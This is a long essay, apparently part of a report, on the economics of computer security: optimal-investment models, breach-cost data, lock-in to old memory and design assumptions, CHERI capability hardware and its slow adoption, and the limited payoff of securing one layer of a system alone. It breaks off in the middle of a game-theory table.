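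If v = 0.5, a = 0.0001 and L = $1 million, the expected loss without extra spending is $500,000. Since vLa is 50, the best z is about $61,000. Spending that much cuts the probability that an attack succeeds from 50% to about 7%, and the expected loss to about $71,000. Spending another $61,000 would reduce the expected loss by only $33,000. A firm that spends the best amount can therefore still expect to lose more to attackers than it spends on stopping them. If L were $20,000 or less, the best choice would be to spend nothing extra, because even the first dollar would save less than a dollar.

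The firm in the example spends 12% of its expected loss. With this function, the best level of spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove a limit of 1/e, or about 37%, for a wider set of functions that includes this one, versions of it in which the risk falls faster, and a second family, S = v^(az + 1).

In the second family, protecting very vulnerable information is extremely expensive, so the best amount to spend first rises with vulnerability and then falls. For a = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, a firm should spend only if its information's vulnerability, v, is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A manager might reason the same way about an old operating system with thousands of flaws, since fixing a few would hardly slow an attacker. Anderson and Moore cite the same model when they discuss why so many vulnerabilities exist.

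### Fixed costs and complete fixes

The 37% limit assumes that a firm can buy protection a dollar at a time. Gordon and Loeb note that if the fixed cost is large enough, it is best to spend nothing. Proving a kernel correct has a very large fixed cost. seL4 took more than $3 million of work, and finishing half the proof would not have given half the assurance. A firm with an expected loss of $500,000 would not pay that much on its own, even for a perfect kernel.

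Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every function that meets their conditions. In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He started with functions in which a finite sum, b, removes the risk completely:

S = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and S = 0 from b upwards

The optimal spending can then reach ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. This share approaches 50% as k falls towards 2, and Willemson explains how to adjust the functions to meet all the original conditions. If the second derivative no longer has to be continuous, k can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100%. Hausken had already exceeded the limit with functions that differ more from the original model.

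The reason is clearest in the extreme case where risk falls in a straight line as spending rises. Suppose spending $450,000 would remove an expected loss of $500,000, with each dollar removing an equal part of it. Every dollar would then save about $1.11, so the firm should spend the whole $450,000, or 90% of its expected loss. A proof that rules out a whole class of flaws may be closer to this case than to the functions with the 37% limit. But Willemson also warns that nobody has reason to think any of these functions describes a real system. The model explains why a firm should tolerate some insecurity, but a real firm can't use it to work out how much.

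### What breaches cost the firms that suffer them

Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied 12,000 incidents collected by Advisen, which supplies data to insurers. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) put the cost of a typical breach at about $200,000, roughly what a typical firm spends on information security each year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the firm's annual revenue. eWEEK's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* compares this with 1.3% for retail shrinkage, which is mostly theft and lost stock, and 0.9% for online fraud. Romanosky suggested that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, Schneier concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

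Other studies from that time gave much higher figures. Insurance Journal (2016) contrasts Romanosky's result with a 2014 Ponemon Institute survey that put the cost of a breach at $3.5 million. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice between a median and an average. In an interview with NetDiligence (2015) about the study, Romanosky called the average "very misleading" because a few breaches, such as those at Target and Sony, cost hundreds of millions of dollars while most firms lost very little.

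Newer studies differ just as widely. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 38,181 American insurance claims with recorded payouts. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on public records such as court cases and company filings. IBM (2026) reports on 602 organisations that suffered breaches, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the average cost of a breach.

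| Study | Period | Median loss | Average loss | Extreme losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 2019–2025 | $83,000 | not published | top 2.5% above $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute | 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | top 5% above $32 million |
| IBM | 2025–2026 | – | $4.99 million | – |

Verizon's median could be too high, because it omits about 31,500 claims without a recorded payout, many of them presumably small, or too low, because it omits uninsured losses and damage to a firm's reputation. Even modest dollar losses can badly hurt small firms. For firms with revenue below $25 million, the median loss was $38,000, but the worst 2.5% of cases cost more than 7% of annual revenue.

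Breaches also seem to be getting more expensive. Verizon's median rose by 80% between 2019 and 2024, while US consumer prices rose by 23%. Cyentia found that the median loss grew fifteenfold between 2008 and 2024, to $2.9 million, and rose from 0.08% to 0.65% of the victim's revenue. But three years earlier, the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2022* (2022) had reported no increase in losses over 20 years. Public records are weak evidence for either conclusion. According to Claims Journal (2020), Cyentia knew of 56,000 incidents at the time, of which about 1,900 had recorded losses.

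Some of the losses would have happened even on a perfectly secure stack, because a verified kernel can't stop an employee from sending money to a criminal. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) traces 85.3% of one insurer's losses in the first half of 2026 to people who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request. But this is one insurer's experience over six months, and attacks on software matter too. Among the public incidents in which Cyentia could identify how the attackers got in, the share involving attacks on internet-facing applications rose from single digits to as much as 38% within the past decade.

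The medians support Romanosky's claim that most breaches are cheap, but they do not show that firms spend the right amount. A firm deciding what to spend doesn't know whether it will have a typical breach or a ruinous one, so the L in Gordon and Loeb's formula has to be an average loss, which in Cyentia's data is 23 times the median. The studies also measure only the losses that remain after firms have paid for their current defences. Judging whether a firm should spend more requires knowing how much the extra spending would reduce those losses.

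### Losses that the firm does not count

Suppose the breach in the worked example would also cost outsiders $4 million. The total loss would be $5 million, so vLa would be 250 and the best amount to spend for the firm and outsiders combined would be about $148,000. The firm would still choose $61,000. If it spent the extra $87,000, total expected losses would fall by $195,000, but the firm's own expected losses would fall by only $39,000, leaving it $48,000 worse off.

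Because of the externality, the firm's reasonable choice is to spend less on security than would be best for society, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. Including outsiders' losses multiplies the total loss by five but the best level of spending by only 2.4, because that level grows roughly with the square root of the loss. Even a large externality might justify only a moderate increase in security spending, at least if this function is realistic.

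Share prices give some evidence of what a breach costs the firm itself. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) found that prices fell significantly after breaches that exposed confidential information, but not after other breaches. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) estimated that firms lost 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach, while Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a fall of about 0.6% after privacy breaches. For a company worth $10 billion, these falls would come to $210 million and $60 million, far more than the median breach costs. But a share price reflects only the losses that investors expect the company to bear, so it will hardly move in response to losses that fall on customers, however large.

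The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how little of the loss from a failure can fall on the supplier. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Parametrix, an insurance firm, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. CrowdStrike's share price fell by 11% on the day and by more than a third within weeks, but within a year it was above its old level. The company also reported keeping 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, who may have judged the product still worth having or found it too much trouble to switch.

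Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its loss at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta capped any liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of the loss Delta claimed. In May 2025, a judge allowed most of Delta's case to proceed, including its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike had to pay. Delta's stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike.

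Losses can also spread through a supply chain. After the August 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the carmaker had to stop production, and its suppliers lost orders. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes damage throughout the British economy. Chubb sells cyber insurance, so it has a reason to stress such dangers, but the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost more than 5,000 organisations a total of £1.9 billion.

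### When one flaw hits everyone

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model and do not consider flaws that each threaten many sets of information. Shared layers create this risk. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 7% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their breaches are independent, there will be about 70 a year on average, and between 54 and 86 in most years. If all 1,000 firms depend on one library and its failure causes every breach, they will lose nothing in 93% of years and $1 billion in the other 7%.

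The average loss is $70 million a year in both cases, and each firm faces the same odds. A firm that cares only about its average loss would spend the same amount in either case. For society, the shared failure is worse, because a thousand firms need repair crews on the same day and customers can't go to another shop. The bill for each firm is then likely to exceed $1 million, so an average calculated from isolated breaches will be too low. The shared failure would also cause no losses in nearly half of all ten-year periods, and a researcher looking at one of those periods might conclude that the library was safe.

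Data on incidents suggest that a few very large ones matter a great deal. Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs* describes insurance claims, and defines large organisations as those with at least $2 billion in revenue. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents that spread from one organisation to others. The median incident cost $90 million and affected 31 other organisations, and the largest affected 800.

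Verizon counts malicious code and serious bugs in critical software as software supply chain incidents. These incidents account for only 2% of claims, but their median claim is three times the overall median, and the top 2.5% exceed $100 million. Even those amounts understate the losses, because insurance policy limits cap them. Dan Geer points out in a Hoover Institution essay that when losses have such extreme outliers, uncertainty about the outliers makes the average uncertain too.

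The PHP shutdowns of October 2026 were also a correlated loss, but most studies of breach costs would miss them, because operators who took their sites offline as a precaution had no breach to report.

### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful missing figure is how much each incident costs people outside the firm. In the worked example, if outsiders lost a tenth as much as the firm, the best level of spending would rise only from $61,000 to $64,000, and Romanosky's suggestion that firms may already be doing the right thing would be nearly correct. If outsiders lost ten times as much as the firm, it would rise to $225,000. Insurance claims and company filings rarely include these outside losses. Moore (2010) proposed in *The economics of cybersecurity* that governments require organisations to disclose security incidents and fraud losses, which would provide some of the missing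 data.

Researchers would also need to know which layer each attacker exploited, and how much extra spending on that layer reduces breaches. Comparing similar firms before and after some of them replaced a component would help show whether risk falls slowly, as in Gordon and Loeb's examples, or can disappear at a finite cost, as in Willemson's. Losses from shared failures are harder to estimate because such failures are rare. Insurers could pool their records by software component rather than by customer, so that 1,000 claims from one flaw would count as one event.

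## The case that old design assumptions lock the industry in

A website operator can upgrade PHP without waiting for anyone else, because the new version runs on the same servers and works with most of the same code. Changing how processors handle memory is harder. A new kind of processor is of little use to buyers until operating systems, compilers and libraries run on it, and the developers of that software have little reason to adapt it until many people own the processor. Economists call this lock-in, because each buyer may be right to keep the old design as long as everyone else does, even if they would all be better off with the new one.

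### How an early lead becomes permanent

Suppose a computing platform's value equals its quality score plus one point for every million users, because more users attract more programs. An old platform has a quality score of 10 and 100 million users, while a newcomer has a score of 40 and no users.

| Situation | Value of the old platform | Value of the new platform |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has moved | 10 + 100 = 110 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
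| 35 million have moved | 10 + 65 = 75 | 40 + 35 = 75 |
| Everybody has moved | 10 + 0 = 10 | 40 + 100 = 140 |

The first user to move would lose 70 points, so nobody moves, although each would gain 30 if they all moved together. If 35 million moved, the two platforms would be equally attractive, and the rest would soon follow on their own.

The economic historian Paul David made this idea famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, and their training gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936 and claimed it was faster, but few people used it. David called the result path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as the merits of the options.

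The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance can decide which of two competing technologies wins. In a simple version of his model, people choose between technologies A and B one at a time. Half of them value A at 10 points and B at 5, and the other half do the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. At first everybody follows their own taste. But if A happens to get more than 50 adopters ahead of B, those extra adopters add more than 5 points to its value, so even people who prefer B choose A. From then on A's lead can only grow. Arthur proved that in such a model one technology is certain to take over eventually, but nobody can tell in advance which one.

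### Whether such traps are common

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence on keyboards in 1990 and found little sign that Dvorak's layout was better. The best-known test in its favour, run by the US Navy in 1944, was poorly designed, and Dvorak himself seems to have been involved. A 1956 study for the US government found no benefit in retraining typists.

They also argued that history can shape an outcome without doing harm. An old choice is a mistake only if people knew of a better option and switching was worth the cost. In the platform example, if retraining and new software cost each user more than 30 points, everybody should stay on their current platform.

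In their view, a trap is also a business opportunity. The newcomer's owner could pay early users to move. The necessary payment falls steadily from 70 points for the first user to nothing after 35 million users, so the total is 1,225 million points. The completed move is worth 3,000 million points to the users, and an owner who could charge them half of that would make a profit. Apple did something similar when it moved its Macintosh computers to new families of processors in 1994, 2006 and 2020, each time supplying software that ran old programs on the new chips.

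David replied, in essence, that this is the wrong test. Users can be unhappy with what they have even when nobody can profit from organising a move. At the lower layers, nobody owns the C language or the convention that a pointer is a plain number, so nobody could collect the gains from replacing them. Apple could collect the gains from changing processors because it sold the whole computer. Its old and new processors also treated memory in much the same way, so developers could recompile most of their C code. Apple's moves show that a company can change its brand of processor, which is much easier than changing an assumption that all the common brands share.

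### Four assumptions from an age of scarce memory

In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod trace much of today's insecurity to design decisions from the 1960s and 1970s. They call these decisions "arguably good choices" for a time when computers were slow, people relied on them much less, and malicious attacks were almost unknown. Four of the decisions matter most here.

Most processors present memory to a program as one long row of numbered bytes. A pointer, the value a program uses to find its data, is one of those numbers. Nothing records how long the data is, so `strcpy` can run past the end of `buf`. Some machines of the 1960s, such as the Burroughs B5000, did store and check lengths, but memory was expensive. The PDP-11 that the inventors of Unix used in 1970 had 24 kilobytes, with 8 left for users' programs. Storing the start and end of the data beside each two-byte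 pointer would have tripled the space it took. Today compilers, kernels and a great deal of C code assume that a pointer is a plain number of a known size.

Dennis Ritchie developed C at Bell Labs in the early 1970s, and he and Ken Thompson rewrote the Unix kernel in it in 1973. Programmers could then move the kernel to a new machine without rewriting all of it, and the C compiler was small enough for the computers of the time. Programs written in different languages now commonly use C's conventions to exchange data. When a Python program calls a library written in Rust, for example, the two usually pass data in the form a C function would expect. That form does not have to include a buffer's length or specify which side may free it, so even programs in memory-safe languages rely on unchecked assumptions about memory when they exchange data.

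Unix also lets a program do almost anything its user may do. In the 1970s many people shared one machine and mostly ran programs that they or their colleagues had written, so the main danger was that one user would read or delete another's files. Now most people have their own computer and run programs written by strangers, and a game can read the user's tax return. Desktop applications, installers and the scripts that companies use to manage servers all rely on this access. Apple and Google restricted each app to its own area when they designed their phone systems, which was easier because there were no old phone apps to break.

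The hardware's own protection is coarse. Virtual memory keeps programs apart by dividing memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and a privileged mode protects the kernel. This was enough to separate a few users' programs, and it needed little extra circuitry. But a single page can hold 256 buffers the size of `buf`, and every library inside a program has the same access as the program. Heartbleed could therefore expose a server's private keys, although the heartbeat code had no need to read them. Kernels and hypervisors depend on this kind of separation.

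### Why Unix outlived Multics

Multics, a large shared operating system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began building in the mid-1960s, put some of the alternatives into practice. It divided memory into segments, each with its own length and permissions, and the hardware checked both on every access. The developers wrote most of it in PL/I, a language in which text normally has a declared maximum length, so buffer overflows were rare. A US Air Force team broke into Multics in the early 1970s, but the system later earned a fairly high government security rating.

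Bell Labs left the Multics project in 1969, and Thompson and Ritchie wrote the much smaller Unix on a spare minicomputer. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, had agreed with the US government to stay out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix and its source code to universities for a small fee. Students learned Unix and took it to their employers. Multics needed expensive special hardware and ran at only about 80 sites, the last of which closed in 2000.

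Around 1990, the Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel offered a general explanation that he called "worse is better". He contrasted designers at MIT, who put correctness first, with the designers of Unix and C, who put a simple implementation first even if it made more work for application programmers. In his example, something interrupts a program while the kernel is carrying out a slow request. The MIT designers wrote complicated code to resume the request automatically. The Unix designers had the kernel return an error code and left the program to try again, and C programmers still write loops to repeat interrupted requests. Gabriel argued that simple software spreads first because it is easy to move to new machines, and that its users get used to its faults while others gradually improve it. His own side had lost, and he later attacked his thesis under a pseudonym.

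Unix's victory is weak evidence that the market chose badly, because a system that ran on cheap machines was better for most buyers. The stronger argument for lock-in is that memory became millions of times cheaper over the following decades, which removed the original reason for leaving out the checks, but by then far more software depended on their absence.

Some of that dependence is invisible. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will rely on each thing it does, whatever its documentation promises. The C function `memcpy` copies a block of memory, and its documentation warns that the source and destination must not overlap. In 2010 the developers of the main Linux C library released a faster version that sometimes copied backwards. This distorted the sound in Adobe's Flash player, which had broken the rule for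 years without ill effects. The library's developers eventually kept the old behaviour for programs compiled before the change. Anyone who replaces a lower layer has to reproduce many such undocumented behaviours.

### The Cambridge call to arms

In a draft dated 28 July 2026 and subtitled "A Call to Arms", Peter Sewell of Cambridge and Jean Pichon-Pharabod of Aarhus University blame insecure infrastructure on lock-in and poor incentives, but also on the way engineers work. Engineers usually describe what a system should do in ordinary prose, which no tool can compare with the code, then test the code on some inputs and repair the failures they notice.

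This leaves contradictions in place for decades. In GCC, a widely used compiler, one stage assumes it matters which piece of data a pointer came from, while a later stage treats pointers as plain numbers. The two researchers call these assumptions fundamentally incompatible. Each permits different shortcuts in the compiled code.

They don't want to start again, because replacing all the systems in use is infeasible. They also expect that if memory-safety problems were solved, problems in higher and lower layers would quickly replace them. They propose writing precise specifications of the interfaces people already use, such as processor instructions, C and operating system calls. Each specification should work as a test oracle, a program that checks a record of what a system did against the specification. Engineers could then test a kernel on millions of random inputs without working out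 the right answer for each. They could later use the same specification in a proof if they wanted more assurance.

This would ease the problem of fixed costs, because specifying only half of a kernel's system calls could reveal bugs. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point to a growing list of successes, including work on Android's hypervisor and Arm's processors, though they admit each took a substantial group many years.

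The two researchers estimate the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than a typical research programme but very little for the industry. No single company would receive most of the benefit, and universities seldom pay people to maintain tools indefinitely. The money would also have to cover teaching, since few courses teach how to write a specification. Both researchers work in this field and would probably gain from such funding. They do not estimate how many attacks it would prevent.

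### How CHERI checks a pointer

CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010, is designed to remove two of the old assumptions, unchecked pointers and coarse protection, while keeping existing C code. It replaces pointers with capabilities, which resemble the tokens seL4 uses for access control, except that the processor enforces them.

A CHERI capability has 128 bits, twice as many as an ordinary pointer. Half hold the address, and the other half hold the limits of the data and permissions such as reading or writing. An additional one-bit tag marks the capability as valid. OSnews' *CheriBSD* quotes Brooks Davis, one of CHERI's developers, on how the tag prevents forgery. The hardware stores tags separately, where programs cannot change them directly. If an ordinary instruction overwrites part of a capability, or a program tries to extend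 the capability's limits, the hardware clears the tag and the capability becomes useless.

In `greet`, the compiler would give `strcpy` a capability for only the 16 bytes of `buf`. Copying a 60-letter name would fail at the 17th byte, before overwriting anything outside `buf`. The attacker would not gain control of the program, but it would probably crash, which could still be dangerous in an aircraft. Capabilities can also confine a library to a compartment with access only to the data it needs.

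The limits do not help if a program releases some memory and later uses an old pointer to it. Software can search memory for such pointers and clear their tags, but *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a study for the British defence ministry, warns that this would probably break compatibility with existing code. The study also finds that by default CHERI seems to address only two of the top ten weaknesses in a standard industry ranking.

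British officials make larger claims. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), a paper from the government's technology department, DSIT, says that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory safety bugs. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), commissioned by the country's public research funder, UKRI, says CHERI can mitigate 70% of known memory safety bugs. If both figures are right, CHERI would mitigate about half of all vulnerabilities.

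CHERI, like seL4, relies on sound hardware. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, simulated physical attacks that flip bits or make the processor skip a check. One or two faults were enough to defeat the protection each time. A real attack would be harder, because the simulator let her place each fault perfectly.

### What it costs to change the code

Developers mostly need to recompile a C program for CHERI rather than rewrite it. In 2021 Robert Watson, one of the project's leaders, and two colleagues reported porting a desktop system of about six million lines by changing about 1,600 of them, or 0.026%. One team in Faily's study changed 39 lines of a 216,650-line library, or 0.018%, and added ten lines to set up its build tools.

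Counting lines makes the work look easier than it is, because finding the right 39 lines can take a long time. According to *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (2025), a usability study, CHERI "rewrites some of the assumptions about how C works". Lower layers probably need more changes than applications, since they handle raw addresses more often. A small percentage can also mean many lines. If the programs for a family of phones came to a billion lines, 0.026% would be 260,000 lines, spread over thousands of companies.

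Larger pointers can also slow programs down, because they take up more of the cache, the small, fast memory inside a processor. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) measured the slowdown on Morello, an experimental CHERI processor and board from Arm. It was significant for small data sets and shrank for those too large for the cache, because the processor then spends most of its time waiting for main memory. Only copying data was no slower.

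On small chips, the main drawback of CHERI is the extra space it takes up. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) gives figures for Ibex, a simple open-source processor core. Conventional memory protection makes the core 42% larger, and CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, makes it 57% larger. Switching from conventional protection to CHERIoT would therefore make the core only about 11% larger. These figures leave out the rest of the chip, and Orensanz Martinez runs lowRISC, the organisation that maintains Ibex.

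### Fifteen teams port defence software

Faily's study is the most detailed test of what happens when outsiders try CHERI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gave Morello boards and up to a year of funding to 15 teams from companies and universities. The teams chose their own software, including flight control components for drones, a smart camera and a Python interpreter. Only one team had extensive experience of CHERI.

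Because the projects differed so much, Faily did not compare them by numbers. He asked each team for a report on its experience and analysed the reports with grounded theory, a method in which the researcher labels passages by theme and combines the labels until new reports add no more. No new themes appeared after the twelfth report. The final analysis used 88 labels and 321 passages, and identified six kinds of obstacle:

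| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | A team could not install a Python package because libraries it needed did not exist for CheriBSD, the main CHERI operating system |
| Scarce knowledge | Guides were out of date, spread over several websites and short of realistic examples |
| Missing tools | After some crashes, the debugger could not identify the faulty source code |
| Technical debt | A build tool inferred the type of machine from the size of its pointers, and 128-bit pointers confused it |
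| Performance | One networking framework at times handled 35% less traffic |
| Unstable platform | Processors reset themselves, and some ported drivers crashed the kernel |

Faily did the labelling himself, and commercial restrictions kept him from publishing quotations. The teams also did far more testing of whether their software still worked than of whether it resisted attacks. They found that CHERI's tools were unusually good at detecting memory errors, and one team suggested testing software on Morello even if it would later run on ordinary chips.

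Most of these obstacles, including the missing libraries, poor guides and weak debuggers, exist because CHERI has few users, and they would improve if more developers used it. The build tool's mistake is a case of Hyrum's law. The slowdown is harder to classify because the teams could not tell whether CHERI or Morello's experimental design caused it.

### Chip makers and software makers wait for each other

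DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) describes a deadlock in which chip makers won't build hardware that has no software to run on it, since nobody would buy it, and software developers won't write for hardware that doesn't exist. Consumers don't ask for either, because few know about the risk.

Suppose it would cost a chip maker £50 million to add CHERI and a software company £50 million to port its programs, and that each would earn an extra £80 million if both did so. Each would then gain £30 million, but a company that went ahead alone would lose its £50 million. The chip and the software are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is available. Each company would therefore invest if it were sure the other would, whereas a firm that free rides on OpenSSL would rather not pay even if all the others did. A convincing promise, or a single public payment to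 get things started, might be enough to get both to invest.

The British government tried this in 2019 with a £70 million programme, which paid for Morello and for projects to port software to it. According to UKRI's evaluation, other government bodies added £30 million and private organisations more than £238 million. Nearly £132 million of the private money went to related work outside the funded projects, which some companies might have done anyway. DSIT puts the totals at over £80 million in public money and £200 million from industry.

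The plan was for Arm to include CHERI in its standard designs, from which it would spread to phones. The evaluators consider this unlikely in the medium term. They conclude that the technology works, but that the cost of updating phone software is prohibitive unless a major supplier demands it. According to DSIT's earlier research, CHERI would also compete for chip space with features that phone buyers want more. The programme produced a working chip, but the makers of phone software still had no reason to expect millions of users.

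The developers then turned to microcontrollers, the small chips in industrial equipment and household devices. Many of these devices run little legacy software, so the established design has less of an advantage. In November 2025, CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) announced a stable version of the design for these chips. It also reported that the first ICENI chips, made for the British firm SCI Semiconductor, were on their way from the factory. SCI raised £5 million in September 2026 to expand production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026).

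Other firms are also investing in CHERI. Codasip, a processor designer, is selling its low-end business to concentrate on it, according to *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026). Wind River is porting VxWorks, an operating system for safety-critical equipment, to CHERI, but under a contract from the British government, according to *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (Oliver, 2026). The government has promised up to £21 million more, according to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*.

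OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chips are in some Chromebooks, plans to make CHERI optional in its next chip. Customers with certified software could use the chip without changing it, while new customers could use CHERI from the start. This is like letting a user in the platform example move without giving up the 100 points from everybody else.

A common standard would help similarly, by letting developers port their software once for chips from many makers. RISC-V International, which maintains a free processor design, was still writing its CHERI standard in November 2025. *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (CHERI Alliance, 2026) found that most users were still evaluating CHERI or building prototypes and early pilots. It listed incomplete standards and the shortage of production chips among the barriers. The alliance is a non-profit that promotes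 CHERI, and by October 2026 its board included people from Google, BT and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to an alliance presentation (CHERI Alliance, 2026). *CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, April 2026) put the availability of chips, including chips that can run Linux, first among the obstacles.

Slow adoption does not prove lock-in, because buyers may think CHERI is not worth the lost speed and extra chip space, especially if they can write new code in Rust. The lock-in explanation fits Apple, which controls both its chips and its operating systems and began selling phones with its own pointer-checking hardware in 2025. Sales of the new microcontrollers will be a better test. If companies designing a device with entirely new software still choose conventional chips at a similar price, old code cannot be the reason.

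## The case that securing one layer alone buys little

A company that builds a device around a CHERI chip gets good protection against buffer overflows. But the chip can't stop an attacker who logs in with a factory password that the device still accepts, or who gets an employee to reveal her password over the phone. That attacker doesn't need a buffer overflow, so the chip may add little security until someone also fixes the other weaknesses.

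### A proposal to rebuild everything

The debate about a secure stack began in August 2021, when Nathan Young asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which charitable projects could grow to spend $100 million a year, a question listed in the forum's *Megaprojects*. One participant wanted to rebuild the whole stack in the open, from the chip through the operating system and compilers to the applications. He imagined 30 senior designers at $500,000 a year each and 50 other engineers at $300,000. That comes to $30 million a year, so $100 million would last a little over three years. Elsewhere in the debate he allowed a decade, which would cost $300 million at that rate. Neither sum includes manufacturing the chips.

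Another participant, who said he was no expert, doubted that a perfectly secure operating system would help much if people ran insecure applications on it over an insecure network. He would rather do the ordinary things well, such as monitoring network traffic, vetting applications and training staff to recognise fraudulent messages, because he expected these to become the weakest link very quickly otherwise. He added that strict security prevents a lot of work. People on classified projects can't use their own computers or favourite software, or even keep a phone in their pocket.

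The first participant agreed that a secure operating system was not enough, but said that ordinary security practices were not enough either. If people follow them well on top of insecure chips, firmware and kernels, attackers move down to those layers. He concluded that the full stack must be secured, and that going from 90% secure to 100% matters far more than going from 50% to 90%.

### Three layers in a row

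Suppose a system has three layers, each with an independent 50% chance of failing in a given year, and any one failure lets an attacker in. The system stays secure for the year only if all three layers hold, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

| Perfect layers | Chance of a breach | Reduction from the latest fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25 points |
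| 3 | 0% | 50 points |

Each fix raises the system's chance of holding by twice as much as the one before, although the work is the same. In general, if the layers hold with probabilities s₁, s₂ and s₃, the system holds with probability s₁s₂s₃, and perfecting the first layer adds (1 − s₁)s₂s₃. The less reliable the other layers are, the smaller this gain is. The online shop depends on at least seven layers. If each had a 50% chance of failing, a perfect kernel would lower the shop's risk of failure only from 99.2% to 98.4%.

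These results depend heavily on the 50% chance of failure. If each of the three layers had a 1% chance of failing, the total risk would be 2.97%. The first fix would lower it by 0.98 percentage points, the second by 0.99 and the third by 1, so each fix would reduce the risk almost as much alone as with the others. The case against fixing only one layer is therefore strong only for systems whose other layers are likely to fail, such as those a skilled attacker has targeted.

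The same test applies to the remark about 90% and 100%. Suppose a layer has 20 exploitable flaws, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one in a year. The chance of a breach is 88% with no repairs, 65% after engineers repair half the flaws, 19% after they repair 18, and zero after they repair all 20. Going from 50% to 90% lowers the risk by 46 points, while going from 90% to 100% lowers it by only 19, so the remark is wrong in this case. Even so, each of the last two repairs lowers the risk more than any earlier one. The remark would be right if attackers were certain to find any remaining flaw, because only the last repair would stop them.

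Most layers still need many repairs. *Reflections on security by design* (Askarov, 2025) reproduces an article by the security researchers David Basin and Srdjan Capkun, who cite a scan of 37.5 million lines of well-managed open-source code. The scan found about 0.45 medium- or high-risk defects per thousand lines, though attackers could exploit only some of them.

### Attackers who choose their route

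Skilled attackers look for the cheapest way into a system. Suppose there are three ways in, which would cost an attacker $10,000, $12,000 and $50,000. Closing the cheapest raises the attacker's cost by only $2,000, however much the defender spent. Closing only one of the other two doesn't change the attacker's cost, because it leaves the cheapest open. Closing the two cheapest raises it to $50,000.

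If Payne is right that applications are often the easiest target and hardware the hardest, attacking the application would cost $10,000 and attacking the chip $50,000. A firm should then secure the application first and pay for a better chip only after blocking the cheaper attacks.

Whether the extra $2,000 helps depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. A thief who expects to make $11,000 will give up, while one who expects $30,000 will take the next route. A foreign government might spend millions, so another $2,000 would hardly matter to it. One forum participant reported that everyone he knew in information security seemed to believe that no feasible spending will protect a network from a determined attempt by the United States, Russia, China or Israel.

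British card fraud is a well-documented case of criminals switching methods when one is blocked. Between 2004 and 2006, British banks replaced signatures in shops with a chip and a PIN. Total card fraud fell from about £505 million in 2004 to £427 million in 2006, but it had reached £610 million by 2008 because criminals had turned to telephone and internet purchases, where nobody checked the chip, and to using copied cards abroad. Some of the increase would have happened without the new cards, because online shopping was growing. The banks still had about two years of lower losses, and fraud in British shops stayed well below its old level.

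### Two suppliers who wait for each other

Usually a different company supplies each layer, so no single company decides whether to fix them all. Suppose one company supplies the firmware and another the kernel, and each layer has a 50% chance of failing. A breach costs 100, a perfect fix for either layer costs 20, and the two suppliers share any losses equally.

If neither pays for a fix, the chance of a breach is 75% and the expected loss is 75. One fix lowers the expected loss to 50, and two fixes lower it to zero. Each supplier's cost in the table is its share of the expected loss plus what it spends on its own fix.

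| | Kernel supplier does nothing | Kernel supplier fixes its layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmware supplier does nothing** | 37.5 each | Firmware 25, kernel 45 |
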